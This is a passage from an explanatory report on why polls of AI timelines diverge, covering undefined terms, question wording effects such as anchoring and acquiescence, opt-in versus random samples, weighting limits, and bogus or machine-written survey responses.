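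In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900. The harder milestone comes about four years later, as it should. Concrete tests make it easier for forecasters to see which milestone demands more, and the general system's need for a robot could by itself account for much of the gap. But a list of tests may not measure what people care about. A machine could pass every test for weak generality and still be unable to do an ordinary job, and one that transforms office work might fail the stronger question because it can't assemble a toy car.

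People often describe both questions simply as Metaculus's forecast for AGI. Grace and colleagues give a single Metaculus median, 2031 as of 2025, when they compare their results with other forecasts. Anyone who quotes such a figure should also say which question it answers.

### Consequences for undefined terms

The American survey did not define "human-level AI", so its median can depend more on how people interpreted the term than on what they expect to happen. Suppose 100 people all believe that chatbots that talk like a person already exist, that a system as good as a specialist at office work is five years away, and that machines able to do every job are forty years away. When asked about human-level AI, 45 think of the chatbot, 10 of the office system and 45 of the machines that do every job, so the median is five years. If six of the 10 had thought of the chatbot instead, the median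 would be zero, and if those six had thought of the machines that do every job, it would be forty, even though everyone's expectations about the technology would be the same.

Real respondents seem to differ in this way. When Public First asked Americans what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, they gave a range of answers.

A loose definition can also bring specialists' estimates close to the public's. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that this already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median in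 the three-to-five-year range. The Cybernews definition requires "a wide range" of tasks while HLMI requires every one, and this very likely explains part of the difference from the 2042 estimate for HLMI. But the researchers in the poll had also seen almost two more years of progress than those who gave that estimate, and a small poll by a news site is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

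Comparing the American public's estimate of five years with the experts' estimate of 2047 therefore does not show how much more optimistic the public was. In autumn 2023, the experts themselves estimated that human-level AI was 24 or 93 years away, depending on which description they had read. The public's estimate is shorter than both. Americans would be far more optimistic than AI researchers under a strict reading of "human-level AI", but the two groups might nearly agree under a loose one.

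A definition in the American survey would have told readers which event the five years referred to and made repeated surveys easier to interpret. It would not have guaranteed a stable answer, since the experts' dates under two careful definitions were 69 years apart. The Sentience Institute defends the undefined terms as a baseline for later surveys, but a baseline is useful only if people mean the same thing by the words each time. If people took "human-level AI" to mean a better chatbot in 2023 and an automated software company in 2027, the median could stay at five years even though the public expected something very different.

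## Why answers about the future depend on the question

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, experts' estimated dates for human-level AI differed by 17 years between two forms of question and by 69 years between two descriptions of the milestone. Psychologists explain such differences by how people produce an answer. Norbert Schwarz describes the steps in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (1988): a respondent works out what the question refers to, searches memory for relevant facts, infers what is missing, and fits the result to the answer format.

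Schwarz was writing about questions on people's own past, such as how often they eat out. People estimating when human-level AI will arrive have no memory of the event, so they mostly have to infer an answer, and much of the information they use comes from the question itself. The effects described below are therefore probably stronger for timelines than for most poll questions. But the classic experiments were about other subjects, so applying their results to AI timelines is an inference unless stated otherwise.

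### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law they had invented. According to HuffPost, between 20% and 40% of people gave opinions on this and similar laws. In one experiment, the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4% when people could say that they hadn't thought much about the issue. HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with an "unsure" option, and 15% still took a side. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 18% did so in a British poll.

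People who give opinions on invented issues do not seem to pick them at random. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked British adults about one of two invented bills each. 15% gave an opinion on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill. Labour supporters were more likely than others to favour the trade bill. The researchers suspect they mistook it for a measure on aid and debt in poor countries, which was in the news. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on either bill, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to give one on the trade bill.

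The term "artificial general intelligence" was probably about as unfamiliar to many Americans in 2023 as the obscure Monetary Control Bill. If respondents took it to mean the chatbots in the news, they would have given an early date, which fits the two-year median for AGI. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on timelines. Researchers could do so by asking when an invented milestone will be reached and counting how many people give a date.

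A 2026 YouGov survey suggests that even the familiar phrase "human-level" can lead people to give an early date. Of the Americans surveyed, 33% said AI could already think better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. So 58% thought AI had at least matched the average person, and anyone who takes "human-level" to mean this has no reason to put it years away. The share who said AI was better exceeded the share who said it was worse by 4 points for the average person, 2 for the average computer programmer and 1 for the average college professor. These margins are almost the same, although most people would surely expect a professor to be harder to match. Many respondents may have been reporting a general impression of AI instead of comparing abilities.

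### Least-effort answers

Forecasting a technology is hard, and people answering a survey have little reason to try. Many settle for an answer that seems good enough, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick called "satisficing."

An experiment Schwarz describes shows that the effort people put into an answer depends on the question. When people were asked how often they had eaten out in the previous month, 62% tried to remember specific occasions. When the period was three months, only 32% did, and 56% estimated. The one-month question produced a figure of about 13.7 visits, while the three-month question produced a monthly average of between seven and nine.

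People may also replace a hard question with an easier one. William Belson concluded from a British study of newspaper readers, which Schwarz also describes, that respondents tend to do this when they find a question difficult. They were asked which papers they had "looked at" in the past three months. Some took "looked at" to mean noticing a paper on a bookstall, while others took it to mean reading it fairly fully. Respondents also often took "three months" to mean just "recently".

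People who can't estimate how many years away human-level AI is may still have an impression of how fast AI is moving, and they can turn that impression into a number. If they do, their estimates should be earlier after a burst of publicity, such as the one that followed the release of ChatGPT, and later in a quiet period.

People who want to answer with little effort should also lean toward early dates when they choose from a list on a screen. They tend to take one of the first acceptable options, and lists of periods usually run from the soonest to the latest, with "never" near the end. In the Swedish survey, however, respondents first had to say whether machines would ever do every job. Answering "no" was the quickest way to finish, so low effort could have lengthened the Swedish timeline. Researchers could test both ideas by reversing the list or moving the yes-or-no question, but no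 published timeline poll appears to have done so.

### The listed periods as a hint

In the 1980s, Schwarz and his colleagues showed that the list of possible answers can change what people report about their own lives. They asked Germans how many hours of television they watched each day. One group chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from a list that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Their paper, *Response scales*, reports experiments with 132 adults and 79 employees. In one experiment, 16.2% of people given the first list reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of people given the second.

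Schwarz's explanation is that respondents assume the researcher knows how much television people usually watch and has put the typical amount in the middle of the list. Someone who thinks of themselves as an average viewer then picks a middle option, whatever amount it gives. A rival explanation is that people know how much they watch but don't want to choose an answer that looks extreme.

Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, compared the two explanations using 142 students at the University of Illinois. Some estimated their own weekly television viewing, some a close friend's and some a typical undergraduate's. If embarrassment caused the effect, the list of answer options should matter most for people's own viewing. The table shows the share who estimated more than ten hours a week.

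| Whose viewing | List with low numbers | List with high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 12% | 44% |
| A close friend's | 14% | 51% |
| A typical undergraduate's | 13% | 71% |

The list mattered most when students described the typical undergraduate, whom they knew least about. This fits Schwarz's explanation, although the differences in effect size between the three groups were not statistically significant. A second experiment with 80 male students gave a similar pattern. The list changed the share reporting more than four glasses of beer on a night out by 15 percentage points when students described themselves and by 45 when they described a friend.

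Most people know even less about when human-level AI will arrive than students know about a typical undergraduate's viewing, so the list of answer options could matter a great deal. Suppose one poll offers "within 1 year", "1–2 years", "3–5 years", "6–10 years" and "more than 10 years", and another offers "within 10 years", "11–20 years", "21–40 years", "41–80 years" and "more than 80 years". People who expect to wait more than ten years can say so in either poll, but that looks like an extreme view only in the first. If Schwarz is right, fewer people will say so in the first poll, so it will give earlier dates.

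No published poll appears to have varied the answer periods at random, and existing results are mixed on whether people tend to pick near the middle of the list. Swedes who gave a date most often chose 6–10 years, the third of six periods, for both human-level machines and medical breakthroughs. They may have been drawn to the middle of the list, but they may also have believed those answers. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, almost half of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, near the early end of the list. This effect can't explain the five-year answer, because that question had no list.

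### Anchors and round numbers

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman published an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65. The participants then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call it anchoring when an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates like this.

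Timeline questions often contain numbers that could anchor people's answers. Asking about the next five years may lead people to give earlier dates than asking about the next fifty. Even when a question is open-ended, earlier questions may supply a number. The American survey of 2023 also asked about a six-month pause in AI development, which 69% supported according to the Sentience Institute. If this question came before the timeline questions, it could have made people think in short periods.

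People can also anchor on their own earlier answers. Someone who has just typed "5" for human-level AI may start from that number when dating superintelligence, which could help explain why both milestones got a median of five years. Nobody seems to have tested whether anchoring affects estimates of AI dates. The nearest experiment is the one that asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X", but its examples gave people real information about other risks as well as numbers to anchor on.

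Rounding can make a forecast date earlier or later. When people say how many days ago something happened, they favour answers such as 7, 14, 30 and 60. For a forecast in years, the equivalents are 5, 10 and 20. Someone who thinks human-level AI is about 7 years away may therefore answer 5 or 10.

The median is less informative when people round their answers. Suppose 48 of 100 people answer five years or less and the other 52 answer ten years or more, with most of the 52 typing exactly ten. The median is ten years. If three people change their answer from ten to five, the median falls to five, and it stays there if another twenty do the same. A median that halves, as the one for sentient AI did between 2021 and 2023, can therefore reflect a large change in opinion or a small one. Researchers could check for rounding without a new experiment by counting how many people typed each number in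 the public AIMS data.

### Calendar years and numbers of years

People may treat "in ten years" and "in 2036" differently, even in 2026, when the two mean the same thing. In experiments that Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and two colleagues published in 2005, people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They were more willing to wait when told the calendar date of the later payment than when told the length of the delay. A wait seems to feel longer, or at least to matter more, when people see it as a number of months or years.

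If the same is true of forecasts, asking people for a number of years should produce earlier dates than asking them for a calendar year. Someone with only a vague sense that human-level AI is "some way off" might answer "five years" to the first question but name a later year, such as 2040, for the second.

This inference is tentative, because Read and his colleagues measured patience about money, not beliefs about the future. Surveys about machine feelings are consistent with it. American respondents who gave a number of years put sentient AI five years away, while members of the public who named a calendar year for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave a median of 2050. But the second group had to name the year in which such an AI would be 50% likely, and the two surveys used different samples and definitions. A proper test would only need to ask a random half of a sample "how many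 years from now?" and the other half "in what year?".

### Describing an event in more detail

Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 1994, says that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

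*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* stands for support. If *A* can happen in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, the theory says that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Listing the ways something can happen reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking.

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to particular causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%. The two split totals add up to 126% instead of 100%, so more detail does not necessarily make people more accurate.

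Schwarz reports an experiment in which a remembered total also grew when the question listed its parts. People recalled an average of 20.5 restaurant dinners over three months when asked one general question, and 26.0 when asked separately about Chinese, Greek, Italian and other restaurants. The experiment was not a test of support theory.

To apply the theory to a timeline, suppose that "human-level AI arrives within 20 years" and "it does not" each have a support of 3, so the judged chance of arrival is 3/6, or 50%. If a pollster describes arrival as happening "through larger versions of today's chatbots, a new kind of algorithm or a copy of the human brain", and its support rises to 5, the judged chance becomes 5/8, or about 63%. If the pollster instead lists ways it might fail to arrive, such as a ban, a war or a chip shortage, and the support for failure rises to 5, the judged chance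 falls to 3/8, or about 38%.

Unpacking, or describing a possibility in detail, can make estimated dates earlier or later, depending on whether the pollster gives more detail about the milestone or about what might prevent it. Pollsters usually describe the milestone in much more detail, so unpacking probably tends to make dates earlier.

But listing what a machine must be able to do is different from listing ways such a machine could come about. Each extra requirement makes the milestone harder to reach, so someone who thinks about the requirements should give a later date. This may partly explain why experts who had just considered several occupations gave such late dates for the automation of all of them. Researchers do not seem to have tested unpacking itself on AI timelines.

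### Agreeing with opposite statements

In a poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". It did not offer "not sure" as an answer.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
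| AI will be so advanced that it helps solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will be so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

A majority thought each prediction likely, including the ones that seem to conflict. Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would do any intellectual task a human can. Similarly, at least 24% must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that people wouldn't be able to control it.

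These answers are less contradictory than they look. An AI could match people at every intellectual task and surpass them at none, although it would be odd for progress to stop there. Some people may take "somewhat likely" to mean a 40% chance, in which case they can consistently call two incompatible outcomes somewhat likely. The "never surpass" statement also includes the claim that AI will continue to improve, and some people may have agreed mainly with that part.

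The lack of a "not sure" option probably matters too. In the same poll, 13% chose "not sure" when asked whether AI would be mostly good or bad for humanity, and about half chose it when asked whether money was a big factor in baseball's World Series. Without that option, people with no view on the five predictions had to call each one likely or unlikely. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. YouGov's respondents rated likelihood instead, but calling a prediction likely is a similar way of going along with it.

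The American survey of 2023 shows the same tendency in its questions about policy. According to the Sentience Institute, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about supporting it, and 37% opposed it when asked about opposing it, which adds up to 108%. Suppose that some respondents agree with any statement and everyone else either supports or opposes the regulation consistently. Then 8% agree with everything, 63% are real supporters and 29% are real opponents. If another 10% would agree with neither statement, the group that agrees with everything grows to 18%, leaving 53% real supporters and 19% real opponents. In both cases, agreement bias inflates the numbers, but more people support the regulation than oppose it.

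Questions that list both sides avoid this problem, and support for slowing AI was lower on one such question. When the Institute offered several views of the pace of development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Agreement bias may not explain the whole difference between 49% and 71%, because a person may favour regulation without thinking the pace is too fast.

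Agreement bias makes timeline estimates earlier if the statement says AI will arrive soon, and later if it says AI will take a long time or never arrive. Yahoo and YouGov's poll shows the problem in predictions about AI, but none of its five predictions had a date and everyone rated the same list. A test would give one random half of a sample the statement "Human-level AI will exist within ten years" and the other half "Human-level AI will not exist within ten years". If the shares who agree add up to much more than 100%, agreement bias is the likely cause. The American timeline question did not ask for agreement, but it assumed that each milestone would be created, which may have had a similar effect.

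### What rough answers can still tell us

Poll answers can still be useful. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses from a competition to judge an ox's weight after slaughter. Many individual guesses were far off, but the median was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% from the true weight of 1,198. In 1992, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued similarly that individual Americans may give careless or changeable answers to polls, but their random errors mostly cancel out, so the opinion of the whole public can be stable and sensible.

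Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. The median of a thousand answers removes most of the effect of random slips, but not an error that most respondents share because they read the same list, saw the same number or took "human-level AI" to mean a chatbot. The people who guessed the weight of Galton's ox could also see it, and some of them were farmers and butchers, whereas nobody has seen a human-level AI or watched one arrive.

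An error shared by all respondents matters less when a pollster compares groups or years. If a question makes everyone's answer three years too early, the difference between two groups' answers is still right. But the error may differ between groups, since someone who knows little about AI probably relies more on hints in the question than a specialist does.

Rough answers may also show how people see AI. When British voters gave opinions on invented bills, their answers reflected their politics. In the same way, a median of five years could be a poor forecast and still indicate that in 2023 many Americans saw AI as impressive, fast-moving and close.

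The best evidence that a survey answer reflects people's beliefs is that it stays much the same when the question is reworded. Support for slowing AI holds up fairly well. The Sentience Institute reports that in polling by the AI Policy Institute, 72% wanted to slow development in both of two versions of the question, while the share who wanted to speed it up was 8% in one and 15% in the more detailed one. Nobody has run a comparable test of the public's five-year timeline, so we can't tell how much of that figure comes from respondents' beliefs and how much from the question.

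## Who answers the polls

Experiments on wording can show how much answers depend on the question, but not whether the respondents resemble the public. That depends largely on how the pollster found them. The Sentience Institute bought its samples from companies whose members sign up to take surveys. The Swedish researchers picked people at random, but only a quarter of them replied.

### Random samples and opt-in panels

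With a random sample, the pollster decides whom to invite, and nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling explains that Pew picks addresses at random from a list of all US homes and writes to the people who live there, who can answer online or by phone. Members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each.

Opt-in companies recruit volunteers by advertising on social media, in apps and through customer loyalty schemes, and pay them a small reward for each survey. Slides from the National Academies (2024) list Prolific, Cint and Qualtrics among the opt-in sources and describe them as relatively cheap. According to Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*, marketplaces such as Cint pass on people from many other companies' panels, so they have less control over who takes part. Prolific competes with those marketplaces, but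 its description of them is plausible.

In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, drawn from three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in sources. Pew published the result as *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. This test works only on questions whose true answers are known from elsewhere, so it can't show how far an opt-in sample misstates the public's view of when AI will reach human level.

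Other researchers doubt that random sampling still deserves its reputation for accuracy. *The Accuracy of Measurements* cites studies of election polls in which opt-in samples did as well as random ones or better, and notes that very few people now respond to random telephone polls. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a random sample is no longer a dependable sign of an accurate survey. Enns and Marshall work for a company that sells both kinds of sample, and Pew runs its own random panel, so both sides have a stake in the question. Pew concedes that some recent election polls with random samples were badly weighted and missed by a wide margin.

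Pew Research Center says that opt-in polls can match polls of randomly selected people when they measure the opinion of all adults on a topic, and that they go wrong mainly on young adults and on rare behaviours and beliefs. An opt-in sample is therefore more reliable for estimating the whole public's median timeline than for estimating the share of people under 30 who think sentient AI already exists.

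### What weighting can't repair

Weighting on traits such as age and education works only if, within each group, the people sampled think like the people who weren't. Suppose 20% of adults use AI every day, but 40% of an online panel do, at every age and level of education. If 60% of daily users and 30% of everyone else expect human-level AI within five years, then 36% of adults expect it, compared with 42% of the panel. Weighting the panel by age and education leaves its estimate at 42%.

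To weight a sample, pollsters also need enough people in each group. The Sentience Institute could not fill all its income and education quotas in 2021 and recommended weighting the data to compensate. This helps explain why the 2021 wave had a smaller effective sample than the next one.

Weighting methods also assume that people answer accurately, as *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out. If a 50-year-old claims to be 22 to qualify for a survey, the analyst counts their answers as a young person's and gives them extra weight if the panel has too few young people.

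### The same questionnaire in two samples

In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute ran the third main wave of AIMS on two samples. It recruited 1,099 adults through Ipsos and the other commercial panels it had used before, and 1,510 through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. After weighting, Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the survey's items.

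That share is less dramatic than it sounds, because with samples of this size a difference of about four percentage points is enough to be statistically significant. The researchers also weighted the commercial sample on six traits and the Prolific sample on only three, which did not include education or income. But the unweighted figures show that many of the differences in who took part were large.

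| | Commercial panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 46.8% | 6.2% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Say sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Say it does not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Say sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

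Only about 11 of the 1,510 Prolific respondents had not finished high school. To match the commercial sample, where a tenth had no diploma, each of them would have to count for about 15 people, so one eccentric answer would be counted about 15 times. The commercial sample did not perfectly match the country either, since the census figure for incomes of $100,000 or more is 38.9%.

People on Prolific had far more experience of AI, and they were less likely to think that sentient AI already exists. Using a chatbot may make it seem less like a mind, or people who join Prolific may have been more sceptical to begin with. But more of them thought sentient AI was possible, so they were not more sceptical about the future.

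The Institute put the two medians for years until AI is sentient in an interactive table, not in the report's text. The difference between the two samples on whether sentient AI exists suggests how these medians might differ. In 2023, the share who said that a sentient AI existed was close to the share who answered "already" on the years question, and "already" answers pull the median down. In the invented survey of 100 people described earlier, 20 answered "already" and the median was five years. If six of those 20 had given numbers instead, spread in the same way as everyone else's, the median would have been ten. A six-point gap between two samples can therefore double the median, although it would have no effect if enough people had typed the same number.

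Recruitment may also partly explain why the public's estimated dates for sentient AI and for AI with subjective experience are decades apart, since the sentient AI estimates came from commercial panels and the others from Prolific.

### How little the demographics explained

If the samples had disagreed only because Prolific's members were better educated or used AI more, analysts could adjust for it. Pauketat and colleagues tested this on six attitude scores with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists often use to study pay gaps. It divides the difference between two averages into two parts:

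average in panels − average on Prolific = Σ *b*ₖ × (difference in trait *k*) + remainder.

Here *b*ₖ is how much the attitude changes with trait *k*, such as age or exposure to AI. The sum is the gap that the traits predict, and the remainder is everything else.

| Attitude score | Panels | Prolific | Share of the gap that the traits explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in AI | 45.61 | 40.62 | −44% |
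| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 4% |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | −120% |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 8% |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | −111% |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | −40% |

A negative share means that the traits predict a gap in the opposite direction. The panels scored 5.0 points higher than Prolific on seeing a mind in AI, but the traits of the people in each sample predicted that Prolific would score 2.2 points higher, leaving 7.2 points unexplained. Exposure to AI accounted for 22% of the gap in caution, but it made the gap in moral concern harder to explain, because people more exposed to AI tend to feel more concern for it.

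Pauketat and colleagues conclude that adjusting for demographics would not easily turn Prolific's results into the commercial panels' results. Their decomposition covered attitudes, not timelines, but there is no obvious reason dates would be easier to adjust. The commercial panels probably have the same problem, since weighting on measured traits that can't explain the difference between two opt-in samples is unlikely to remove the whole difference between an opt-in sample and the public.

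The researchers call the commercial sample "nationally representative", which here means that it resembles the census on six traits. The comparison shows that at least one sample misrepresents American opinion on most items, but not which one, because both consist of volunteers. In a comment on the report, Pauketat declined to favour either sample and mentioned unmeasured biases. She estimated that Ipsos costs 40–50% more than Prolific and takes about twice as long.

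*Data quality in online human-subjects research* gives some reason to prefer Prolific's answers. It compared five sources of participants and found that people from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than people from Qualtrics, Mechanical Turk or a pool of students. It did not test Ipsos. People who pay attention may still differ from the rest of the country.

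### People who don't answer truthfully

Pollsters call people bogus respondents if they join opt-in panels only for the rewards and click through as many surveys as they can. In an earlier study, Pew estimated that they made up 4–7% of opt-in samples, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare answers the most. In December 2023, an Economist/YouGov poll suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes that result as almost certainly wrong. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* reports that very few young people agreed when Pew Research Center put the question to its random panel. In another opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear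 submarine. Among people who claimed to be Hispanic, 24% said they had such a license, compared with 2% of everyone else.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested ways of catching bogus respondents in an opt-in sample of 11,114 people surveyed in November 2024. The questionnaire asked whether they used an invented social network, had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. Mercer also looked for people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, which very few truthful people could do. They made up 7% of the sample, compared with 1–2% of respondents in random panels in a similar test Pew published in 2023.

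| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Matching to voter records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an irrelevant or nonsensical written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of listing an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Matching people to voter records made the data worse, because it required a name and address, and most of the people who refused to give them were genuine respondents. The automated screening improved the data, but it would have rejected 48% of the sample. Even accurate screening can make a result worse if it removes one of two errors that cancel out. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied in the sample, although Trump had just won the election by about two points. Removing bogus respondents, who tended to say they had voted for the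 winner, gave Harris a lead of 3 to 7 points.

The order effect gives a rough idea of how many points the earliest dates might gain from being listed first in a timeline poll, although Mercer's questions were about other subjects.

Random panels have careless members too. Gallup (2026) ran quality checks on its own random panel and on opt-in panels. Respondents failed an average of 0.7 checks on Gallup's panel and 1.9 on the opt-in panels.

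Bogus answers could also explain part of the difference between the two AIMS samples. If 11% of sincere people in both samples thought that sentient AI existed, and 7% of the commercial sample said yes to everything, the commercial figure would be 17%, as observed. The commercial sample's higher scores on both moral concern and perceived threat would also fit if more people in it agreed with whatever they read. But bogus answers can't be the whole explanation, because adding 7% who say yes to everything to Prolific's answers would lower the "not sure" share from 25% to 23%, whereas the commercial sample had 38%.

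The checks in the Institute's 2023 surveys may have missed some of these people. To pass one check, respondents had to choose "Agree", so anyone who agrees with every statement would have passed without reading it.

### Answers written by machines

The newer worry is that people will use AI to take surveys for them. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a synthetic respondent in 2025 that passed the usual quality checks. He also calculated that in national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 synthetic answers could have changed which candidate was ahead. That is about 1% to 5% of a 1,000-person sample.

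Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that measured how often survey responses looked machine-written. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies did, compared with around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined to join the project, objected that outsiders can't verify the claims because Prolific has not released the detector. The test also used ordinary chatbots, so it is weak evidence that the detector would catch a program designed to escape notice.

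The flagged answers were mostly poor. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, attributes them to the crude scripts that online surveys have faced for decades rather than to chatbots, because the chatbots in his test did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. This is a long-run problem for pollsters, since checks for careless answers won't catch a chatbot that answers carefully.

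Opt-in panels give people a stronger financial incentive to cheat. In Pew's example, someone with five automated accounts that each completed 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey would earn $30,000 a month, while a cheating member of Pew's own panel would earn about $22.

Machine-written answers probably had little effect on the five-year figure, which dates from mid-2023. They matter more if someone repeats the question now to compare results. Ordinary fraud can already discredit a prominent survey. Meneses, in *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, describes the withdrawal of a widely reported 2024 survey that had found rising church attendance in Britain.

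### What five per cent can do

Suppose that 1,000 people, excluding those who answer "never", say how many years away human-level AI is. 150 answer "already", 130 type a number from 1 to 4, 200 type 5, 200 type 10, and 320 type a larger number. Since 480 people answered five years or less and the next 200 answered ten, the median is ten years.

If 50 of the 1,000 respondents, picked at random, are replaced with people who answer without thinking, the other 950 still answer in the same proportions, so 456 of them say five years or less.

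| The 50 careless people | Share answering "already" | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 1,000 sincere) | 15% | 10 years |
| All choose "already" | 19% | 5 years |
| All type a number from 1 to 5 | 14% | 5 years |
| All type a number above 10 | 14% | 10 years |

In the second and third rows, 506 people say five years or less, so the median falls from ten years to five. The drop is this large only because the sincere answers were almost evenly split between five and ten. If 440 of the original 1,000 had said five years or less, the careless answers would have raised that number only to 468, and the median would still be ten. In general, if 5% of answers are careless and all at the low end, the median is the sincere answer 47.4% of the way up the list instead of the middle one. If they are all at the high end, it is the one 52.6% of the way up.

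Every careless "already" adds to the share of people who give that answer. If 5% of the sample choose it carelessly and the true share is *a*, the poll shows 0.95*a* + 0.05. In 2023, 20% of respondents said that sentient AI already existed, which would mean a true share of about 16% under this assumption. A true share of 1% would appear as 6%.

Comparisons between age groups are distorted more, since Mercer found that people who say yes to everything were concentrated among those who claimed to be young. In 2023, 25.6% of Americans aged 18 to 35 said that some AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older. If 10% of the younger group and 2% of the older one said yes to everything, the sincere shares would be about 17% and 9%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 8. The 10% is Mercer's figure for people under 30, and the 2% is a guess.

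### Reading a methodology statement

A good poll comes with a methodology statement, and Mercer's is a useful model. It gives the survey dates, the company that supplied the sample and the marketplace behind it, every trait used for weighting, the census survey that supplied the targets, and the number of people who passed each check. It also discloses that the survey set no demographic quotas, and the questionnaire is attached.

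Readers of a timeline poll should first check how the pollster found respondents. Pollsters can use quotas and weighting to make a sample of volunteers "nationally representative" or "census-balanced". If the sample was random, the pollster will describe the list it was drawn from, usually addresses or phone numbers, and ideally give a response rate, such as the 25.4% in the Swedish survey.

Most polls weight by age, sex, ethnicity and education, and few by anything connected with AI. It helps if the pollster reports how much respondents use AI, because readers can compare that with other surveys. The effective sample size, if given, shows how much the weights adjusted the sample. For the 2024 AIMS wave it was 1,023 out of 1,099 respondents for the commercial panels and 1,269 out of 1,510 for Prolific.

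In the statement, the pollster should also report how it caught careless respondents, how many it removed, and whether it removed them before or after seeing their answers. Trap questions about impossible claims are a more convincing check than a single instruction to pick a certain answer. If the statement lists no checks and the sample is opt-in, readers should distrust any share below about 10% and any result for young adults alone.

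Who ran the poll also matters. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) reports that a little-known firm, Median Strategies, admitted in August 2026 that it had invented polls in Wisconsin and Los Angeles as a "short-term social experiment". Some researchers blamed the news outlets and poll trackers that had published the numbers without vetting them. Published raw data, like the Sentience Institute's, let outsiders check the pollster's calculations but can't rule out fraud.

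## What repeated surveys and passed dates show about accuracy

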